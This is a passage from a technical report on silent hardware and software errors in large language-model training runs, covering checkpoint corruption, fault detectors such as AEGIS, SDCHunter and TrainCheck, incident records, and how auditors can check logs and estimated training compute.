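Some faults leave a record that points to the wrong cause. In one ByteDance job, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens among different parts of the model. The program crashed several operations later because two sets of data had different sizes. The log showed an ordinary software error at a line of code that was correct.

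Auditors can learn more if the trainer also logs gradient norms, skipped steps and the size of each weight update. When the Berlin researchers injected faults into the backward pass, the update size jumped immediately and the loss then rose gradually. But these measurements can also jump for reasons unrelated to hardware. A trainer who blames a spike on a faulty chip needs stronger evidence, such as the chip getting the same calculation wrong again.

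### How far the results apply to frontier runs

Frontier models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, and their developers train them on thousands of chips for months. The injected faults are also much more frequent than real ones appear to be. The Berlin study's largest model trained for about 32 hours on one GPU with roughly 100 faults, or about three per GPU-hour. Large operators have reported fewer than one detected incident per million GPU-hours. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a single incident can involve a defective chip that makes many errors before anyone notices.

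Ma and colleagues used real faults, but they trained each model entirely on one unhealthy machine. In a frontier run, one bad machine would contribute only a small part of each gradient, so averaging would dilute its smaller errors. But an infinite value from that machine could waste a whole training step across thousands of chips. Larger models may also trigger faults that smaller ones do not, and longer runs give small differences more time to grow.

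Measuring the errors can change how often they occur. One of the unhealthy machines rarely made errors when the researchers paused to compare results after each part of the model, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared results only once per step. The pauses probably reduced the load on the chips.

The results that follow from the arithmetic carry over best to frontier runs. A flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous number in a model of any size, averaging gradients spreads an error to every copy of the weights, and Adam retains part of a bad gradient after the fault has gone. The experiments also show that the loss curve can look normal despite thousands of wrong calculations, since one clear example is enough to establish this. The percentages carry over much less well. For instance, *LLM-PRISM*'s figure of 57% to 76% is not an estimate of the share of faults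 that would be harmless in a frontier run.

The ByteDance cases come from large production jobs, so they are the evidence closest to frontier conditions. They show that real faults can cause loss spikes and damaged checkpoints at that scale, though they include only faults that someone eventually noticed.

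## How are logs and checkpoints lost or damaged when the arithmetic is right?

Even when every chip computes correctly, software can damage a training record while saving it, moving it or restarting a run from it. The software may lose, truncate or overwrite records without signaling an error, which is called silent data loss. It may also produce a record that looks complete but describes a state the run was never in.

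In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent model-training errors with known causes. They attributed 12% to hardware, 32% to users' own code and 32% to training frameworks. Most of the sample came from public bug reports, so these shares are a poor guide to the causes of errors on a company's private cluster.

### How many machines save one checkpoint

In a large run, each machine saves its own piece of the training state, called a shard. A typical save has four stages:

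1. Each machine copies its shard from GPU memory to its ordinary memory.
2. Training continues while background programs write the shards to shared storage.
3. The software writes a metadata file, an index of what each shard contains.
4. Once every writer has reported success, the software adds a small marker file to show that the checkpoint is complete.

Writing checkpoints in the background saves a lot of time. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports measurements from Argonne National Laboratory for a model with 20 billion parameters. Saving its 232 GB checkpoint stopped training for 23.6 seconds if the chips waited for the write to finish, and for 5.4 seconds if they didn't. But when 512 or more machines wrote without any limit, their traffic competed with the training traffic on the same network and made the job fail.

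Each stage can fail without an error message. The copy in stage 1 has to finish before the optimizer next changes the weights. If a slow machine is still copying at that point, its shard will contain values from two steps, even though the file has the right name and size.

In stage 2, a machine may crash while its shard is still in ordinary memory, or a full disk may cut a file short. Training continues during the write, so the log can contain hundreds of further steps after a checkpoint that never reached storage. If the software logs "checkpoint saved" at the end of stage 1, that entry will be wrong whenever the write then fails.

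Data parallelism creates identical copies of the model, and some trainers save only one of them. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, the machines holding one copy each write part of it to the checkpoint. At a restart, one group of machines reads the checkpoint and sends the weights to all the others. If the copies had come to differ before the save, the restart would make them identical and erase the evidence of the difference. The Laguna developers guard against this by regularly comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights across copies.

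The metadata in stage 3 can be out of date. Suppose a job first saves on 64 machines, later restarts on 48, and reuses the same folder. Sixteen old shards may remain, and an old index would still list them. File names alone may not show which files belong to a checkpoint. After the BigScience research collaboration published full checkpoints of BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter language model, a forum user asked whether the branch `global_step95000_universal` was missing weight files for layers 0 and 1. Someone replied that they were "not 100% sure", but thought that the numbering skipped some layers and that another file held the shared embedding weights. A complete list of expected files, with sizes, would have answered the question.

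In stage 4, the marker is useful only if the software writes it last, because a marker written too early makes an incomplete checkpoint look finished.

### Shards from different steps

Engineers call a save atomic if it either succeeds as a whole or leaves nothing that software could mistake for a checkpoint. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) argues that many checkpoint systems wrongly treat a checkpoint as consistent once all its shards are in storage, even though the shards could come from different steps.

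A companion paper, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), gives a formula for the risk of a partial save. If each of K pieces reaches storage with independent probability q, the chance that some arrive and others don't is:

1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K

The subtracted terms are the chances that all the pieces arrive and that none do. With q = 0.9999, the chance of a partial save is about 10% for 1,000 pieces and 63% for 10,000. The paper concludes that non-atomic checkpoints are "the expected outcome" at frontier scale. That seems too strong, because the formula leaves out retries and completion markers. Retrying failed writes raises q, and withholding the marker from a partial save stops anyone from using it by accident. The paper doesn't measure how often non-atomic checkpoints occur in practice.

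A mixed checkpoint, such as one with weights from step 1,000 and optimizer state from step 999, is harder to spot than a partial one because every file is present and has the right size. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* warns that training resumed from such a checkpoint may later diverge or quietly get worse. One stale step may often do little harm, since Adam's running averages change slowly. But unless the original run restarted from this checkpoint, it was never in the state the checkpoint describes, so a replay from the checkpoint won't match the later record.

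### What restarts do to the log

After a crash, the software goes back to the last usable checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports one or two GPU failures a week during the BLOOM run. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so it lost about an hour and a half of training per hardware crash on average.

The repeated steps have the same step numbers as the lost ones. A text log that appends each entry will contain both versions, while a dashboard that stores one value per step may keep only the second. If it does, a compute estimate based on the dashboard would be too low, because the chips did the work twice.

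Developers also return to earlier checkpoints on purpose. BigScience's notes, *lessons learned*, describe rolling a run back and changing the learning rate to get past unstable training. Marin, an open model-development project, was training a 32-billion-parameter model when the loss spiked and did not fully recover. Its engineers tried skipping the problematic step, then switching optimizers, and finally changing the attention layers. Such attempts create branches that share a history and may reuse the same step numbers. All the branches use compute, even though the finished model comes from only one.

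A restart can also restore the wrong data position, so that the run skips some examples or repeats others, and the log may not show it. At iteration 85,376, for example, the BLOOM log in BigScience's *tr11 176B ML* records 158,692,272 samples and 325,001,773,056 tokens. The token count is exactly 2,048 times the sample count, which matches the sequence length in tokens. This is weak evidence that the run processed the right examples, because software can calculate one counter from the other.

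Other entries never reach the log. A program that collects metrics in memory before writing them will lose the latest ones in a crash. A job can also hang without crashing. In one job that Foreman describes, the log recorded step 37 at 21:06:41 and then nothing for 30 minutes, until a monitoring program killed the job. No error message identified a bad machine, so the software replaced one blindly and restarted. An auditor shouldn't treat that replacement as evidence that the machine was faulty.

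Recorded times can also be hard to interpret, because different machines and people write the records. BigScience recorded in its notes that the BLOOM run moved to fewer machines at "9pm PST" on 4 July 2022. The US west coast was on daylight time then, so the writer may have meant 9pm PDT, which is an hour earlier. Either way, it was already the morning of 5 July in France, where the machines were.

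The following invented log shows how these problems combine. Both machines normally take 20 minutes to train for 100 steps.

| Machine | Machine's own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | Saved checkpoint at step 1,000 |
| A | 10:20 | Step 1,100, loss 2.31 |
| B | 10:15 | Loaded checkpoint from step 1,000 |
| B | 10:35 | Step 1,100, loss 2.33 |
| B | 10:55 | Step 1,200, loss 2.29 |

One reader might conclude that A crashed soon after step 1,100 and that B, whose clock was at least five minutes slow, took over. On this reading, a single run repeated 100 steps. The slightly different loss at step 1,100 could come from a wrong position in the data or a different order of additions.

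Another possibility is that the clocks were right and B started while A was still running. The two would then be branches on separate chips, perhaps with different settings. A may have continued long after its last surviving entry, in which case the trainer used more compute than the log shows. Scheduler records of which job held which chips could show which interpretation is right, provided the scheduler's own clocks were accurate.

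### The BLOOM-176B case

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 GPUs at the Jean Zay supercomputer in France, starting on 11 March 2022. Tensor parallelism split most of the weight matrices across sets of four GPUs. Each GPU in a set kept a full copy of the normalization layers, called LayerNorm, which contain less than 1% of the model's weights. These copies should have stayed identical.

A bug in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, made the GPUs' copies of BLOOM's LayerNorm weights diverge. Jiang and colleagues explain that DeepSpeed clipped the gradients for these layers on only the first GPU in each set of four. BLOOM's clipping limit was 1, so if the gradient norm was 4, the first GPU would divide its LayerNorm gradients by four while the other three used them at full size. The GPUs then made different updates to copies that were supposed to stay identical.

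The loss still looked healthy, and no error appeared. The problem became visible only when someone tried to merge the shards into a single model, which can hold just one version of each LayerNorm weight. The checkpoints were invalid in that sense, even though each shard may have been an accurate copy of what its GPU held.

To measure the damage, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the weights raised the loss on held-out test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

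The BLOOM engineers found the fault by luck while investigating another error. Accounts of the timing differ. In one part of their paper, Jiang and colleagues write that detection took 10 days and that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days. Their conference slides give 10 days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it.

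The project's own records fit the slides best. In *Sync layer norm* (2022), thomasw21 and another engineer worked on a repair on 24 and 25 March, 13 to 14 days after the run began. Their code averaged the LayerNorm weights across GPUs whenever the model used them. The other engineer called it a workaround until they could fix the higher-precision copies of the weights, so the full clean-up may have taken longer. These dates support a total of about two weeks, but they don't confirm that nobody noticed the problem for the first 10 days.

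An early version of the repair nearly caused a new fault because the averaging code overwrote each stored weight with the sum of all the copies every time the model ran. The engineers changed the code to work on a temporary copy. The changes listed in the notes for DeepSpeed's own update, *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, include extending gradient clipping to the parameters on every GPU in a tensor-parallel set.

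An auditor who replays the training with the same faulty software and the same division of work could reproduce the divergence, and the record would pass. With a different division, the auditor would first have to merge the copies, which changes the model, so the replay would fail even if the trainer was honest. BigScience told its engineers to expect a tiny change in the loss when converting a checkpoint for fewer machines, because the conversion averaged some weights. An auditor therefore needs the conversion script as well as the files.

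Published summaries may omit such episodes. Hugging Face called the training "surprisingly smooth and without major problems" and did not mention the LayerNorm fault.

### Damage after the files reach storage

A complete, consistent checkpoint can still become corrupted on disk. In the largest well-known field study, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram and colleagues (2008) examined 1.53 million disks over 41 months and found more than 400,000 cases in which stored data no longer matched its checksum. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file will almost always have a different one. Corruption on different disks in the same storage system was not independent, so keeping two copies in one system gives less protection than it appears to. Storage hardware has changed since the study, so these numbers don't give a corruption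 rate for today's checkpoints.

Mistaken deletion can destroy far more at once. In December 2021, faulty backup software deleted about 77 terabytes of research data, some 34 million files, from storage attached to Kyoto University's supercomputer. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had updated a script meant to delete old log files. It replaced the script while the old version was still running, which left a variable undefined, and the script deleted users' files instead. Fourteen research groups lost data, and four of them could not recover it from backups. An auditor could not replay training from checkpoints lost this way, even though the trainer's explanation would be honest.

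### Checksums, test restores and copies

A checksum can detect only damage that happens after it is calculated. If the storage system calculates the checksum when a shard arrives, it will miss any damage that happened in transit. The trainer should therefore calculate the checksum while the shard is still in the machine's memory, then read the stored file back and check it against that value.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a checksum test used in a project that trained a reasoning model on machines around the world. The training machines calculate a checksum for the whole checkpoint and send it with the files. Each receiving machine reassembles the checkpoint, calculates the checksum again, and discards the copy if the two checksums differ.

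Checksumming a checkpoint should take little computing time. Each full BLOOM checkpoint took up 2.3 TB, or about 48 GB for each of the 48 training machines. Assuming one processor core can checksum 1 GB per second, each machine would need about 48 seconds on one core, and it could do this in the background between saves three hours apart.

A matching checksum shows that the stored bytes are the ones the software captured. *SCOUT* (2026), which describes a system for locating faulty machines during training, notes that those bytes may still be wrong. Restarting from the newest checkpoint can bring back a chip's earlier error, so the system resumes only from checkpoints that have also passed a numerical check. Checksums also offer little protection against a dishonest trainer, who can edit a file and calculate a new checksum. Preventing that requires a commitment held by someone else.

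A test restore checks more, because it loads the checkpoint and runs a few steps. It can reveal a missing shard or unreadable metadata, and comparing those steps with the log may expose a wrong data position. Reading the files can be quick. Foreman reports read times of 55 to 63 seconds for the 232 GB checkpoint.

But the auditor also needs suitable hardware or a way to convert the files. In *Problem with bloom-1b7 finetuning*, a forum user tried to load a smaller BLOOM model's training state on one machine, when the original run had used 16. The suggested workaround was to discard the optimizer state and start with a new one, which is acceptable for fine-tuning but makes an exact replay impossible.

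Copies in a separate system protect against disk faults and faulty scripts. BigScience copied its training logs every hour to Hugging Face's public site, and its *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) has a version history that goes back to the first day of the run. A loss at the supercomputer would have destroyed at most about the last hour of those logs. The trainer still controlled the account, so the copy protects better against accidents than against falsification.

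### What it costs to keep checkpoints

BigScience worked out the size of a full BLOOM checkpoint from the number of parameters:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |
| Higher-precision weights | 4 |
| 16-bit weights used in calculations | 2 |
| Total | 14 |

For 176 billion parameters, that comes to about 2.3 TB, which the team confirmed by measuring a saved checkpoint. The 16-bit weights alone took up 329 GB. A checkpoint of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same contents would take up about 5.7 TB. Auditors can also use the rule as a quick test, since a checkpoint much smaller than expected may be missing shards or may not belong to the claimed model.

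Trainers save often because crashes are frequent. Foreman suggests choosing an interval at which the time spent saving roughly equals the work lost in crashes. A crash loses half an interval of work on average, so if a save takes *s* seconds and crashes come every *M* seconds, the interval is √(2sM) seconds. With a 23.6-second save and a crash every three hours, that is about 12 minutes. Keeping every 232 GB checkpoint would then take about 28 TB a day.

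Trainers delete most checkpoints. For recovery they need only the latest sound one and perhaps a few older ones in case of hidden damage. The BLOOM team lost training time when it ran out of disk space, and it wrote in its notes that saving more often would require deleting checkpoints "pretty often" too. The team set a minimum of one full checkpoint for every 10% of the run.

That rule requires only about 23 TB for ten checkpoints. Saving every 100 iterations and deleting nothing would have taken roughly 2,000 TB by iteration 85,376. But keeping fewer checkpoints means an audit needs much more compute. BLOOM took about a million GPU-hours to train, so replaying the run from one retained checkpoint to the next would take around 100,000 GPU-hours. A replay between two checkpoints saved three hours apart would take about 1,150.

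A compromise might be to keep some pairs of full checkpoints from neighbouring saves. Ten pairs would need about 46 TB and let an auditor replay ten short intervals. If the trainer could predict which pairs it would have to keep, it could run only those intervals honestly. The auditor would therefore have to choose each pair during the run, after the trainer has saved both checkpoints but before it deletes either.

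## How are silent errors caught during a run?

Trainers can catch silent errors by testing chips outside the run, watching the loss and gradients, checking the arithmetic, or checking that the software obeys certain rules. Each method misses errors that another would catch. After an alarm, the trainer usually removes a machine and goes back to an earlier checkpoint. If nobody records these steps, an auditor can easily mistake them for tampering.

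| Approach | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline hardware tests | Chips that fail standard calculations | Faults that appear only with certain data or workloads | Often hours per test |
| Anomaly checks on loss and gradients | Errors large enough to disturb training | Most small errors | About 1% of running time or less |
| Redundant or checksum-based arithmetic | Wrong results, even if the loss looks normal | Calculations it doesn't cover and, with checksums, errors too small to distinguish from rounding | About 1–4% if selective, far more if complete |
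| Checks of software invariants | Bugs that break a known rule | Wrong numbers that break no rule | Up to about 11% |

### Testing chips outside the run

Meta runs two kinds of tests across its fleet. Fleetscanner tests machines that engineers have already taken out of service for work such as a firmware upgrade, and needs 45 to 60 days to cover every machine. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work, so it covers the fleet in days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for software errors that cluster on particular processor cores, without running any tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but doesn't define the measure.

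These methods do less well on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues tried several on GPUs with confirmed defects. Standard hardware diagnostics found 30% of them, the popular stress test GPU-Burn found 20%, and Hardware Sentinel found 17.5%. The best offline method, which searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, found 37.5%.

Lei and colleagues report that the vendor's diagnostics found only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, so the sample is biased towards faults that such tests miss. For comparison, they cite a detection rate of about 70% from another production system, where finding one faulty GPU took more than eight hours. A certificate that every chip passed its tests is therefore weak evidence that the chips computed a particular run correctly.

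### Watching the loss and gradients

Trainers already log the loss and the gradient norm, so monitoring them adds almost no overhead. But when Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps, and the gradient norm caught 17%, after 109 steps. Checking whether the optimizer's running averages had left their expected range caught 33%, after an average of 25 steps.

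The Berlin study, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, proposes a detector that watches the size of the weight updates. After each step, it calculates the root-mean-square update for each group of weights and takes the largest, R. It flags the step if R has changed by more than

μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the last step, and α sets the sensitivity. The researchers used α = 0.05. If the gradient norm rises by 1, the limit is 20 times the usual change, but if it rises by 100, the limit is only twice the usual change. An infinite or NaN gradient norm always triggers an alarm.

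The software repeats any step the detector flags. In the study's 10,000-step runs with injected faults, repeating flagged steps returned the final loss to its fault-free level for all three model sizes. The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. The study used no naturally faulty hardware, so it did not measure how many real errors the detector catches.

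The researchers also switched the fault off while the software repeated the step. A real defect may still be present during the repeat, and some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed every time, so a trainer would do better to repeat the step on another chip.

The detector is designed to ignore errors that leave the update close to its normal size. This makes sense if the aim is a good model, but the ignored errors still change the weights, so a run that used the detector can fail an exact replay.

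### Checking a multiplication with sums

Software can also check the arithmetic directly. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap test. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 72 | |

The software can work out the row sums without using C. It adds up each row of B, giving 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those two numbers:

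- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

For the column sums, it adds up the columns of A, giving 4 and 6, and multiplies those by B, which gives 62 and 72.

If a faulty chip returns 58 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and subtracting the difference of 8 corrects it. Row sums alone would identify only the row, and they would miss two errors in the same row that cancelled out.

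In general, the row check compares (AB)**1** with A(B**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. For n × n matrices, it adds about n² multiplications to the product's n³, so it adds relatively little computation when the matrices are large.

The check misses errors that were already in A before the multiplication, because both sides of the comparison use the same wrong numbers and still agree. It is also hard to extend to non-linear operations, which make up the rest of the model. According to the Berlin study, Ma and colleagues tried the check on their defective machines mostly without success, which suggests that those faults lay outside the matrix units.

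### How rounding sets the threshold

With small whole numbers, any mismatch means a fault. But training uses rounded numbers, so the two sides usually differ slightly even on a healthy chip. For instance, bfloat16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so a result of 50.1 is rounded to 50. A row can contain thousands of these rounding errors. The software therefore needs a threshold, the largest difference it will accept as rounding. If the threshold is too low, healthy chips set off alarms, and if it is too high, real errors go undetected.

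The classical threshold is K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative size of a rounding error. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) points out that the formula behind this threshold requires K × u to be at most 0.01. In bfloat16 with K = 4,096, K × u is about 32, so the threshold does not apply.

Khosla instead measured about 80 million differences from fault-free calculations and chose a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. The threshold caught 304 of 400 simulated flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target he had set in advance. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. Those tiny errors may do little harm to the model, but an exact replay would detect them.

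*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) adapts the error-detection threshold to how much the numbers vary. An earlier method set thresholds 160 to 4,200 times larger than the actual rounding errors. V-ABFT reduced this to 48 to 158 times for bfloat16, with no false alarms in testing. An error many times larger than the rounding errors can therefore still go undetected.

Even rare false alarms add up in a large run. If 10,000 GPUs each checked 1,000 multiplications per step, a rate of one in a million would produce about ten false alarms every step. A practical system needs a second test to tell which alarms are real.

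### AEGIS

AEGIS is the system behind Lei and colleagues' 35 million GPU-hours of monitoring at ByteDance. It uses two main kinds of check.

The first is the checksum. A GPU's matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in a 32-bit format, rounding to 16 bits only at the end. AEGIS calculates its sums before that rounding. In tests with artificial errors, checksums taken after the rounding worked as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. AEGIS also has a checksum for attention, which distributes each token's gradient in proportions that add up to 1, so the total gradient going in should equal the total coming out.

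The second kind of check compares calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each result. With deterministic software and a healthy chip, the two results are identical to the last bit, so the check needs no threshold. These comparisons produced most of the detections, partly because they cover more kinds of operation and partly because AEGIS checksums only a sample of calculations.

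An alarm goes through these stages:

1. **Sensing.** As soon as a selected calculation finishes, AEGIS computes its checksum difference or fingerprint.
2. **Saving the evidence.** If a checksum difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part, such as the row with the largest discrepancy. It also raises the threshold temporarily, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again if no more alarms follow.
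3. **Queueing.** The saved data, or the pair of fingerprints, joins a queue so that training can continue.
4. **Verification.** GPUs work through the queue while they wait for other pipeline stages, with a short extra period at the end of each step. AEGIS repeats the suspicious calculation and compares the results bit by bit, or compares the two fingerprints.
5. **Reporting.** If the results differ, AEGIS reports the device and the calculation, and the trainer can restart from an earlier checkpoint.

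The exact comparison in stage 4 filters out alarms caused by rounding, but a mismatch doesn't always mean a bad chip. One alarm came from buggy software that read invalid data and then wrote outside its allotted memory.

AEGIS slowed production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the fullest set of checks caused an average slowdown of 2.35%. The team also ran training ten times on each of the eight faulty machines that had mostly passed the vendor's diagnostics. AEGIS found all eight, though no single type of check did. This result may overstate how well AEGIS detects faults, because its own checks seem to have already exposed some of them before the test.

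AEGIS also issues warnings when one GPU's checksum differences are far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same work, for instance a million times larger. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Three others came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common. An auditor should treat these warnings as reasons to investigate a chip, and only the bitwise mismatches as confirmed errors.

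### SDCHunter and other comparisons between copies

AEGIS runs all the time, while SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues describe, starts only after a visible problem, such as a crash or a loss spike. It returns to a recent checkpoint and replays the same model on the same data, because many defective GPUs fail only under the exact conditions that exposed them.

This works only if healthy machines always produce identical results. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds and the order of additions and communication during both normal training and diagnosis. The team measured a difference in step time of less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%. Fixing the seeds and ordering would also help an outside auditor replay part of the run.

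SDCHunter first looks for the faulty group of machines. Suppose a job trains 128 copies of the model in parallel. SDCHunter divides them into 64 pairs, gives both copies in each pair the same data, and replays fewer than 100 steps. It then compares hashes of the values that pass between pipeline stages. If the hashes in a pair differ, a third copy on spare machines can show which copy is wrong. The trainer removes the faulty group and resumes from the latest verified checkpoint, usually within an hour.

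SDCHunter then replays the problem step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time comparing every intermediate result. The first mismatch shows which calculation went wrong and on which GPU. Engineers then repeat the failing workload on that GPU to confirm the fault. Checking after every GPU operation made training nearly eight times slower, so it would be impractical across a whole cluster.

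SDCHunter slowed training by less than 4% in tests and caught 91% of injected faults, on average three steps after they occurred. The paper also reports that SDCHunter found 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but those were probably just the GPUs that SDCHunter itself had identified. It had found 40, and the percentages in the comparison fit a sample of that size. A GPU that never caused a visible problem would not be in the sample.

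Trainers can also routinely compare copies of the model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a bug that Poolside, which trained the models, found by comparing weight hashes. The checkpoint software had left one copy with more precise optimizer settings than the others. Poolside also traced gradient norms of around a million to a single faulty machine. But weight hashes can't reveal an error that the copies have already averaged into their gradients, because it affects every copy equally.

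Meta describes a more expensive option in which spare "shadow" machines repeat randomly chosen training steps. If their results differ from the originals, training stops while engineers investigate the machines involved.

### Checking the software's rules

Checks on a chip's arithmetic can pass while the training is wrong, because a working chip will correctly execute a faulty program. TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, looks for broken invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training. For example, GPUs holding copies of the same weights should have identical values at each step. The LayerNorm bug in the BLOOM run broke this rule.

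Training software changes too quickly for people to write all these rules by hand, so TrainCheck infers them from examples:

1. It runs sample training programs that it assumes are correct, and records their function calls and values.
2. It looks for relationships that fit one of five templates, such as two values being equal or one call always happening during another.
3. It looks for a condition that separates the cases where the relationship holds from those where it fails. If it can't find one, it discards the rule.

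In the third stage, TrainCheck looks for conditions that explain when a relationship holds. When it compared pairs of weights across GPUs, 38 pairs differed for every one that matched. But the matching pairs had the same name and step, and the training software had marked them as not split between GPUs. TrainCheck therefore inferred that weights meeting these conditions should match. It discarded another relationship, which held 99% of the time, because no meaningful condition explained the exceptions.

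Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 known errors. It caught 18 of them within one training step, compared with 3 for the other methods they tried. It also found 6 new bugs. With 100 rules active, it typically slowed training by less than 11%.

TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was under 2% across 63 training programs, but its alarms can be less reliable in a real investigation. When it examined one program that had stopped learning, 48 of its 100 alarms were false. Of the false alarms, 26 flagged a missing function that the model was never meant to use. The 52 correct alarms pointed to the real problem, an optimizer that wasn't properly connected to the model's weights.

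Another checker, *TTrace* (2025), found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training across many GPUs. Such tools won't detect a wrong multiplication if the result breaks no rule, and TrainCheck doesn't evaluate choices such as the learning rate.

### What an incident should leave in the record

These systems alert engineers who need to get the job running again. An auditor reading the log months later needs more detail and may have nobody to ask, since some failures are handled without an engineer. Poolside's software, for example, automatically replaces failed workers and resumes from the latest checkpoint. The recovery software should therefore write the incident record itself.

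Take an invented job on 10,000 GPUs that needs 10 seconds per step. It saves a checkpoint at step 41,000, at 14:00. The monitoring system later confirms an error at step 41,260, and the job stops at step 41,300, at 14:50. At 15:10 it restarts from step 41,000 with a new GPU. A useful record would contain:

| Entry | Example | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The GPU's serial number, its machine and its place in the job | Find other runs that used the same chip |
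| Step | Error confirmed at step 41,260, job stopped at 41,300 | Work out which checkpoints may be damaged |
| Evidence | Both fingerprints, the saved inputs, software versions and later test results | Check that there was a fault |
| Rollback point | Step 41,000, with the checkpoint's checksum and the reason for trusting it | Start a replay from the right state |
| Discarded steps | Steps 41,001 to 41,300, with their original log entries | Count the compute they used |
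| Replacement hardware | The new GPU's serial number and when it joined | Match the job to the scheduler's records |

A faulty device may also have affected runs before the one in which engineers caught it. Poolside's faulty machine, for example, had already caused symptoms in earlier runs, but only subtle ones. Engineers who find a bad chip should therefore note the fault in the records of every run that used the chip.

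Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly affects the loss only once in 10,000 steps, it may damage ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices. The record should list the suspect checkpoints so that an auditor doesn't replay from one by mistake.

Sometimes the trainer doesn't roll back. After Poolside isolated its faulty machine, training continued through what the report calls a short correction period. An auditor needs to know about such decisions too, because an exact replay of the affected steps on healthy chips would fail.

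The discarded steps in the example used about 8,300 GPU-hours, which belong in the run's total compute.

If the trainer records none of this and the software deletes the abandoned log entries, the log jumps from step 41,000 at 14:00 to step 41,001 at 15:10. The scheduler shows that the job held 10,000 GPUs throughout, so about 11,700 GPU-hours are unexplained. The auditor could reasonably suspect that the trainer used them for an undeclared job.

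If the software overwrites the old entries instead, the finished log has no missing steps. But an auditor who copied it at 14:50 will find that the timestamps of 300 steps have changed, and probably some of the loss values too. Editing the log to hide something would leave the same signs.

A dishonest trainer could also invent a hardware fault to explain a real gap. The auditor can ask for the chip named in the record and repeat the saved calculation on it. If the result is wrong again, that supports the trainer's account. A correct result is much weaker evidence against it, because many real faults are intermittent.

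## How much compute do the records show, and what can confirm the figure?

An auditor can estimate a run's total compute by counting either the operations the model needed or the machine time the trainer used. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the two methods give about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These estimates agree fairly well for one run, but the difference, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is most of the compute needed to train a second model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. To rule out a second model, an auditor has to account for all of the chips' time and needs some evidence that the trainer doesn't control.

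### Counting the operations

A dense model uses every weight for every token. The forward pass needs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass needs about four. This gives the standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how developers can estimate their compute under the AI Act.

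*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports the same total. It probably used the same formula, so the match shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

An auditor can check P against a checkpoint and D against the metrics and data logs. Meta's batches grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then, after 2.87 trillion tokens, to 16 million. At those sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens would take roughly 1.1 million steps, which is consistent with the 1.2 million steps in Meta's learning-rate schedule. If a log showed half as many steps, the auditor would need an explanation.

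The formula goes wrong in several situations:

- Long sequences. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, this adds about 4% at 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072, if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores. Counting those as well doubles both figures. NVIDIA uses 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per 8,192-token sequence in its benchmark of the model, 9% more than the formula gives.
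- Sparse models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so P should include only the active ones.
- Frozen weights. If the trainer keeps some weights fixed, each of them needs about four operations per token instead of six.
- Missing stages. The formula covers only the tokens that someone enters into it. It can't reveal a later round of training that the trainer left out.

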